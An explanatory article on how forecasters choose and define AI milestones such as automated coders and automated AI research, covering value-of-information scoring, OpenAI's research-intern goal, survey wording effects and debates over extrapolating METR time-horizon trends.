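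The tasks that are easiest to score tend to be artificial. A mechanical search can play chess well without any general ability to reason, though people once treated the game as a test of reasoning. AI has often passed tests of this kind sooner than expected, while self-driving cars, which have to work on real roads, have repeatedly taken longer.

Real work is also difficult to use as a yardstick because AI changes which tasks remain to be done. Suppose a forecaster tracks the percentage of open requests for improvements to free software that an AI can handle. Once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving only the ones it can't do. The percentage would stay near zero however good AI became. Only two milestones in the article seemed to meet every requirement: a top score in the Putnam mathematics competition, and a robot that can do the laundry in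 a house it has never seen.

Ease of measurement influences AI companies' research as well as the forecasts. In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Jakub Pachocki says OpenAI used mathematics as a "north star" because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem, and the problems can be as hard as anyone likes. If companies train models for capabilities they can score, those capabilities will tend to arrive first. A forecast of such a capability may then be accurate but a poor guide to less measurable ones. By April 2026 Pachocki was shifting attention from mathematics to how useful OpenAI's models were in real research.

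The charge is only partly fair to AI 2027, because the causal argument would be a reason to choose coding even if nobody had measured it. But by the same argument, research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results) is at least as important, and forecasters have far less data on it. Similarly, OpenAI can easily count the code its staff produce, but it doesn't know how closely that count tracks research progress.

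### Questions chosen for what their answers would teach

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to make the choice systematic. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and looked for earlier events that would be most informative about the answer. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

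Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. To score a question, the researchers asked forecasters how likely the event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened.

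Call the distant event *U* and the nearer event *c*. The score depends on how far each possible answer would move a forecaster from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*. The measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average movement, weighted by how likely each answer is:

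VOI = P(c)·D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c)·D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Suppose a forecaster gives *U* a 10% chance. Event A has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 30%. To be consistent, the forecaster must drop to 5% if A does not happen, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%. The forecast moves by D(0.30, 0.10) = 0.154 if A happens and by D(0.05, 0.10) = 0.017 if it does not. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044.

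That number means little until one compares it with the most anybody could learn. An oracle that revealed whether *U* will happen would remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty, which is −0.1·ln 0.1 − 0.9·ln 0.9 = 0.325. Event A is therefore worth about 14% of an oracle. Two more invented events show what the score rewards:

| Event | Chance it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of an oracle's value |
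|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| B | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 6% |
| C | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

Event B would be far more alarming than event A, but it scores less than half as much because it will probably not happen. Whether event C will happen is very uncertain, but neither outcome would change the forecast much.

The real scores were mostly small. Among eight superforecasters, the top question scored 6.3% of an oracle's value and asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. The second scored 3.6% and asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came third with 1.7%. A popular question about when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions due to resolve by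 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

These results favor concrete harms and revenue over general levels of intelligence, but they depend heavily on who is asked. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of worried experts put it at 16.8%. Both groups ranked the question about people losing access first among those for 2030, but a "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by about 13 and only double the experts'. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the same institute, found that the best questions for worried forecasters and for skeptics were mostly different. The worried forecasters cared most about progress in alignment (making AI act as people intend), and the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies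 and demonstrated harm.

The method also has weaknesses. The team used snap judgments of about a minute each to cut 75 questions to 13, and these judgments predicted the later scores poorly. A question they kept at random from the bottom half received the experts' second-highest score. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions.

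### An AI researcher, because a company plans to build one

A forecaster can also adopt a milestone that a company has set for itself. In the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (October 2025), Jakub Pachocki announced two such goals. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", and by March 2028, it wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could carry out larger projects on its own. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the company might be totally wrong and had missed goals badly before. He still thought setting a dated goal was more useful than trying to define AGI in a way that satisfied everyone.

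The announcement did not specify a test for the intern. Pachocki later described it as a system that could take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. When the interviewer asked in April 2026 how he would know that OpenAI had succeeded, Pachocki said that an intern works alone for a shorter time than a full researcher and needs a more specific task, such as trying out a particular idea for improving a model.

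On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It now defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents. The agents were also succeeding more often at tasks of several lengths.

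Most of this evidence shows how heavily OpenAI uses its agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures the work people hand to agents, not the number of researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents needed more human steering as tasks became more complex. They also did very little high-level planning.

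OpenAI probably met its goal in a modest sense, but the terms were so loose that an outsider could hardly have shown otherwise. The September definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate, so an AI that sometimes completes a three-day task with help can satisfy it. The October 2025 wording required a meaningful speedup. OpenAI reports that many of its staff feel there has been one, but cautions that research as a whole probably won't accelerate as fast as its usage figures. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published its own assessment.

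The goal for 2028 has the same problem. In 2025 Pachocki spoke of a fully automated researcher, while the September post describes one that works under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In March 2028, a system could easily meet one of these descriptions but not another. A forecaster who adopts the target gains a milestone that a rich company is trying to reach, but should write a stricter test for it in advance.

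### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI, the most popular choice, as a milestone. Writing in AI Snake Oil after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they compared AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it worked once it exploded, and because it had an immediate impact, helping to end the Second World War quickly and changing the balance of power. They expect that AGI will not be as easy to recognize and will not have an immediate impact.

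They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, concern AI's effects, which depend on the world as much as on the AI. For example, a system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. The most common kind relies on test scores, but companies can build systems that do well on the tests without being useful elsewhere.

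Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have an immediate impact. Businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganize before a new technology pays off, which took decades with electricity and computing. They therefore think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which people grant by deciding what it may do, so they think no level of capability automatically takes control away from people.

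The strongest argument for treating automated AI research as a different target from AGI is that a company can use an AI researcher internally, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team names automated AI research as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

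That answers the point about immediate impact only if automated research goes much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will. They argue that AI already does a significant part of AI research, and that progress could still stall because of computing costs, the need for real-world data, or researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that self-improvement might have sudden effects even if wider adoption is slow, which makes early warning important. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this risk, because AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other. This gives forecasters a reason to choose automated AI research over AGI as a milestone.

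The two sides later wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it came within a decade. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

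They also agreed that automating one part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because another part would then hold it back. They disagreed about what happens once AI does all of it. AI 2027 predicted rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected a shortage of real-world data or some other obstacle to limit them. Even so, the article quotes the two critics admitting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

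Automated AI research would be less visible than a bomb because it would happen inside a company. All the authors agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and they wanted the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

They also began work on measurements that could show early which side is right. McCaslin and colleagues offer a score for choosing such measurements, called the value of discrimination, which estimates how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. A question about whether AI will soon beat experts on today's tests would score poorly, since both sides already think it may. A question about how much research speeds up as AI takes over more of it should score much better.

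## How the definition is written and how its wording moves the date

Forecasters who have chosen automated coding or automated research as a milestone still have to decide how good the AI must be, how much it may cost, and which people to compare it with. They write these definitions in four main ways: as a numerical specification, a choice a company would make, a loss of productivity, or a list of tests. Definitions with similar names can describe events years apart, and some of these events would be very hard to confirm.

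### The superhuman coder: a specification

Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder (SC) of AI 2027 by the number and speed of the agents a company could run. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers could therefore run 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

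The agents must handle coding tasks from every researcher's specialty, but they only have to carry out experiments, not think of them or decide which to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company, but they left this out of the definition.

The two thirtyfold requirements, on cost and speed, make the date later. In one of the forecasters' methods, going from human cost and speed to meeting these requirements takes a median of 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress by Lifland's estimate, and 13.5 months by FutureSearch's. With the same beliefs about AI, tenfold requirements would have given an earlier date and hundredfold requirements a later one.

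AI 2027 also published a looser wording in its *Takeoff Forecast*, which describes an AI that does the best coder's job "but faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". An AI five times as fast as the best engineer could fit that description and still fall far short of the specification.

To check the specification, an auditor would need to know the company's computing budget, choose a fair set of tasks, and compare the agents' times on them with the best engineer's. The milestone requires only that the company be able to run all those agents, so the company could reach it without anyone making the comparison.

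### The automated coder: a hypothetical choice

In December 2025 the forecasters moved to a weaker headline milestone, the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's April 2026 wording defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company faces this choice, but it is easier to picture than the earlier milestone's thousands of very fast agents.

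The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) contains a more exact test. Suppose a company removed all its human coders and spent 5% of its computing power on the AI. If the work went as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI, the AI is an automated coder. Let *A* be the output of the AIs alone, *H* the output of the people alone, and *B* the output of both together. The milestone arrives when

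A ≥ H

This test doesn't involve *B*, so people may still be very useful after the milestone is reached. Suppose the people alone would produce 100 units a month, the AIs alone 150, and both together 400. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has an automated coder (AC). But without the engineers, its output would fall 62.5%, from 400 to 150. The forecasters also describe AC as an AI that can "fully automate" the company's coding, which many readers will take to mean that people no longer contribute anything.

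Automated Coder (AC) is easier to reach than Superhuman Coder (SC) because the AIs only have to match the existing staff. The forecasters considered AC a more appropriate milestone and noted that its efficiency requirement was weaker. The 30x figures in SC's definition had probably also become less useful to them, because their old model attached a research speedup to each milestone, while the new one calculates how much AI speeds up the work as it improves.

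The switch from SC to AC seems to bring the date forward by about a year. With Lifland's estimates, the new model gave a median of late 2030 for AC, while a single run with every input at its median reached SC in December 2031. Because one figure is a median and the other comes from a single run, the difference is only a rough guide. Even so, anyone comparing the 2025 dates for SC with later dates for AC needs to allow for the change of milestone when judging how far the forecasters moved.

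Even the company would find it hard to confirm AC. It could estimate *H* by taking AI away from randomly chosen engineers, and *B* by observing those who keep it. To measure *A*, it would have to stop all its engineers from working, and no company will do that to test a forecast. It could give the AIs one project with no human help, but that project might still depend on tools and decisions from staff elsewhere.

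Executives could also prefer to keep their engineers even if *A* were greater than *H*, for reasons unrelated to output. They might not trust the AI, or might want a person to take responsibility when something fails. These reasons count under the April wording but not under the exact test.

The exact test also places the AI in a present-day company. Otherwise, the AI could pass without improving, because engineers who had not written code unaided for years would be slower without AI, which would lower *H*.

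### Productivity without people

Cotra defines the full automation of AI research by what a company would lose without its staff. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines the leading company firing all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, AI research is fully automated. When *A* and *B* stand for research progress instead of coding output, the condition is

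A > 0.75 × B

The company in the example above would be nowhere near this threshold, since its AIs alone produce only 37.5% of what they produce together with people. Cotra calls the figure of 25% "pretty arbitrary", and also describes three thresholds that don't need a chosen percentage:

| Threshold | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone can make some progress | A > 0 |
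| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people | A > H |
| Supremacy | The work would go faster without people | A > B |

Parity makes the same comparison as AC, but for the whole of AI research instead of just coding.

Cotra uses farming to explain adequacy. If farmers had to give up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if all farmers disappeared, output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't run farms by themselves. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess AI has reached supremacy, since a person who joins a strong program can at best approve its moves.

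Adequacy would come first but would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to AIs that could barely do it. Supremacy should be easier to detect, because companies that kept people in the work would start to fall behind those that didn't. Cotra thinks that if teams of agents replaced all human researchers today, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

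Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. If "a couple" means two, Cotra's forecast for when AI will be able to do AI research is two, four or five years, depending on which milestone counts. Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years. The three-year gap between adequacy and supremacy would hardly matter in a forecast that put adequacy 50 years away.

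Cotra applies the same thresholds to AI production, which includes making chips, building factories and generating power. Supremacy in production would come well after AI became barely self-sufficient, because AIs and robots would have to outperform people at a huge range of physical work.

A forecaster can also set a threshold for the share of research tasks that AI can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this. Its model assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks and does them much faster than people, research speeds up by a factor of

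1 / (1 − f)

AI that does 90% of the tasks would make research 10 times as fast, and AI that does 99% would make it 100 times as fast. The choice of threshold also affects the date. In the model, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve as software becomes more efficient. If the curve is logistic, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more growth in the logarithm of efficiency than going from 50% to 90%. The author spent about 15 hours building and writing up the model and warned that some of its assumptions might change, so 2032 is a rough estimate. Anyone checking the milestone would also need an agreed list of research tasks and a way to weight them.

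### A list of tests

Metaculus has a question about "weakly general AI" that relies on tests instead of an imagined company. One system has to do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of questions about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
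- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game.

An outsider with access to the system could run most of these tests, but some details would be hard to settle. The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019, so someone has to decide which newer test is equivalent. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 75th percentile. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and only its developer could check.

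The tests are also little help in judging whether an AI company could manage without its programmers. An AI might pass every test and still be unable to run a long software project, or it might do a great deal of research while the Metaculus question stayed open because nobody had tried it on the Atari game. Outsiders can check the result, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know when AI research will speed up.

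Like OpenAI's goal of a research intern, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 came without a precise test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the phrase more precisely before estimating the chance that the prediction would come true, which it put at around 6% under that definition. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wanted it to include intermediate steps that people could check before the final date.

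### How much the question changes the answer

The largest known wording effect comes from a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable. The AI Futures Project cites medians of 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second.

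The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, 93 years after 2023 instead of 24. This is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the gap.

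The earlier questions may have contributed to the 69-year gap by bringing difficult cases to mind. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind. It doesn't measure the time between two stages of technology, as the gap between Cotra's adequacy and supremacy does.

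The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers can give either the probability that AI will reach a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability reaches a given level. People tend to give later dates when they are given the year and estimate the probability, although the two forms should produce the same forecast. The AI Futures Project takes such effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject.

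The wording also made a larger difference than the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that year, the median moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations, while the two 2023 medians were 69 years apart. Researchers gave these answers before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so 2047 is no longer a good guide to what experts expect, but the gap is still a good reason to read the question before using any survey date.

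### Late-2026 forecasts side by side

Several well-known forecasts appeared within three weeks in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The table lists each forecast next to the event it refers to.

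| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
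| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in the debate | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in the debate | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in the debate | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
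| Erdil, in the debate | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo expects the automation of AI research in 2027, while Erdil expects "full automation" in 2040, a phrase that Patel's summary leaves undefined. If it includes physical work, someone could accept both dates without contradiction, despite the 13-year gap. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, which is compatible with his median of 2040.

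The real disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about the intelligence explosion, and a better definition would not settle it, since both give a probability for the same event by the same date. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AIs would use a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data much more efficiently, and so produce still better AIs. Erdil doubts the evidence is strong enough to expect this process to continue for long, and puts the chance at perhaps 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks automated research will more likely than not accelerate progress a great deal, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

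The event that Kokotajlo and Erdil both forecast combines a result, AI that surpasses every human expert, with a cause, a software-only singularity. If AI reached that level in 2028 because companies had built far more data centers, the result would have occurred without the cause, and the two could disagree about who had been right. Their forecasts would be easier to compare if each gave one probability for the result and another for the software-only singularity.

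Patel and the AI 2027 forecasters are much closer. They describe nearly the same kind of AI researcher, and their dates overlap. Their forecasts for AI that matches or beats experts in every field are also compatible, since a 35–65% chance before 2028 leaves much of the probability for later years, including those up to 2030. The AI Futures Project and thezvi disagree slightly about the AI researcher in 2027, and thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

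Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. This remark doesn't fit in the table because it includes no probability, and "naively" indicates that it is the result of a simple extrapolation. Listing it beside Erdil's 2040 would wrongly suggest that both are medians.

Which of two people seems more optimistic about AI's progress can also depend on the milestone. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, one commenter expected AC sooner than Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts at nearly everything later, so neither simply has "shorter timelines". As thezvi points out, people also use that phrase for the time until AI affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead.

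### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster assumes people will do. The April 2025 forecast for SC excluded slowdowns by governments or companies, but its overall estimates allowed for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. Later material from the AI Futures Project implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, although some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged the confusion and decided that all their forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible.

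They argued that this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. It separates a question about technology from a question about politics. A government deciding whether to intervene may want to know how soon the milestone would arrive if nobody intervened, but someone planning for what will actually happen also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is

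0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The forecaster can truthfully call the milestone likely under the stated condition while thinking that it will probably not arrive by then.

The condition that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible" makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If the milestone arrives on time, the forecast looks good even if there was some delay along the way, but if it doesn't, the forecaster can reply that development went slower than it could have. No company ever meets the condition, taken literally, because it could always have bought more chips or skipped a safety check.

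In November, Lifland and colleagues used a narrower condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Under this wording, accidents and ordinary inefficiency don't excuse a missed forecast, but it doesn't specify how large a slowdown counts as substantial. A two-week pause presumably wouldn't excuse a miss and a two-year international halt would, but a six-month pause at one leading company is harder to judge. The forecasters could remove much of the ambiguity by setting a threshold in advance, or by agreeing to extend the deadline by the length of any pause.

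The same forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause. If companies agree to one, the forecast will no longer apply, and nobody will learn whether its date was right. The best remaining evidence would be how closely measurements of AI had matched the forecast before the pause.

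## Using a measured trend to date the milestone

Forecasters get most dates for automated coding by deciding what value of a proxy would amount to the milestone, then extending the proxy's past trend until it reaches that value. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland named the two biggest weaknesses of this method when the proxy is METR's time horizon. People disagree wildly about what horizon automated coding requires, and it is very hard to work out the shape of the curve that leads there.

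### The April 2025 calculation

The simpler of the two forecasting models behind AI 2027 extrapolates the time horizon directly. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. This estimate was a compromise between METR's doubling times of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, because the faster figure relied on few data points.

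The two forecasters chose very different thresholds for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's middle estimate was about 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years. These are units of working time, with 160 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year, so the thresholds are about 250 and 20,000 hours. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *H* is the threshold, the number of doublings between them is

n = log₂(H / H₀)

Jurkovic's threshold is about 1,000 times 15 minutes, or 10 doublings. Lifland's is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings.

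Under plain exponential growth, every doubling takes 4.5 months. Starting from March 2025, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months, in December 2028, and Lifland's after 73 months, in April 2031.

Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth and Jurkovic 40%. In their version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. Adding up *n* doublings gives

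4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The horizon now reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 29 months, in August 2027, and Lifland's after about 37, in April 2028. Both forecasters also gave a 10% chance that growth would slow, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. The table shows the months needed to reach each threshold on each curve, including both ends of Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold.

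| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Slowing growth | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (Lifland's low end) | 9.3 | 64 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 72 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 168 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 work-years (Lifland's high end) | 23.2 | 366 | 104 | 41 |

With Lifland's threshold, the choice of curve moves the date by almost 11 years.

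### Why one threshold is eighty times the other

Lifland judged that an AI able to do six-month projects at a real AI company fairly consistently could automate large coding projects. He then raised the requirement to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tests are easier than real projects, for example in giving clearer feedback. The people METR timed were also not the best in their field and did not know the code in advance. When METR asked such people to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as those who already knew it. A task that METR rates at 10 hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between half an hour and two hours.

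Jurkovic drew the opposite conclusion from the same group of people. If they were scored the way METR scores an AI, their time horizon would be only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform them at many coding tasks once its own horizon reached 90 minutes. Jurkovic thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. But a superhuman coder has to do all the coding, so Jurkovic's argument supports an early date for a weaker milestone better than it supports a low threshold for the superhuman coder milestone.

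Neither forecaster could check a threshold against experience, because no AI had come close to reaching it. Lifland's interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400.

### What the simple calculation omits

The full forecasting model adds about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release. These adjustments would move Lifland's superexponential date from April 2028 to about July 2028, but the model's median with Lifland's inputs was August 2027, nearly a year earlier.

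The main reason is that the model also assumes AI will speed up research before the milestone arrives. In Lifland's middle estimate, AI made software progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. In the model, half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power, so an 8.5-fold speedup in software would make overall progress almost five times as fast.

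The model applies this speedup to every curve, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially over calendar time. It also draws its inputs at random from wide ranges and repeats the simulation thousands of times, so its median may differ from a result calculated from the middle value of each input.

### A curve that reaches infinity after 45 months

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a critique of the forecast, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. As the number of doublings grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total time never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028 whatever the threshold. In the table above, raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years adds more than five years under exponential growth but only 13 months under superexponential growth.

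The starting horizon has no effect on the date of infinity either. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, with *d* below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after

T / (1 − d) months

This formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the threshold, so an AI that began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes.

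In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues argued that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. In their view, a less capable AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

Suppose the starting horizon were 15 seconds, which is 5.9 doublings below 15 minutes. The first doubling would take 4.5 / 0.9^5.9, or about 8.4 months, and the horizon would take 84 months to become infinite. The extra 39 months are the time it takes to grow from 15 seconds to 15 minutes.

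That answers the objection about the starting point, but the threshold still has very little effect on the date. When the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that multiplying the threshold by 1,000 would add almost no time once the curve is near infinity, Lifland broadly agreed, though he said it depends on how strongly superexponential the growth is. On this curve, the 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only eight months.

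The date depends much more on *d*, for which the forecasters had little evidence. With Lifland's threshold and the same 4.5-month start, the simple calculation gives:

| Time saved on each doubling | Months to 10 work-years |
|---|---|
| 15% | 28 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 8% | 42 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 1% | 68 |

### Whether doublings should get faster

The paper's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from a hypothetical AI that is better than people at every coding task, however long. Such an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time at every length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so if people ever build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

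The argument depends on measuring tasks by how long people take. The time horizon covers only tasks that people can finish, so an AI could have an infinite horizon even if other tasks were too hard for it. The argument uses the example of human programmers sped up 100 times. If a typical attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time. A sped-up programmer who could recognize the successful attempt would therefore exceed the 80% success threshold.

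Filan pointed out that an AI could be better than almost everyone and still have a short horizon on METR's scale, because METR times only successful attempts. A task that one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes this person an hour, counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completes such tasks 30% of the time would far outperform people on them, but its 50% horizon would be under an hour.

Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it might grow exponentially until long after AI has automated coding. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded in April 2025 that they did not know how much the argument showed about the range they were forecasting. They need another argument, about skills, to support an earlier acceleration. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing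 up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between long tasks, so an AI that has them for one long project should need little more for a longer one.

Lifland tried to turn this intuition into a number. He estimated how hard various jumps would be before checking what his answers implied for *d*. When he compared the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks, he got a *d* of about 0.93, so the longer jump would be about two-thirds as hard. When he compared one to four weeks with one to four years, he got about 0.7, so the jump in years would be about one-seventh as hard as the jump in weeks. No single value of *d* fits both answers. The group kept the simple formula anyway and later used a middle value of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past results badly.

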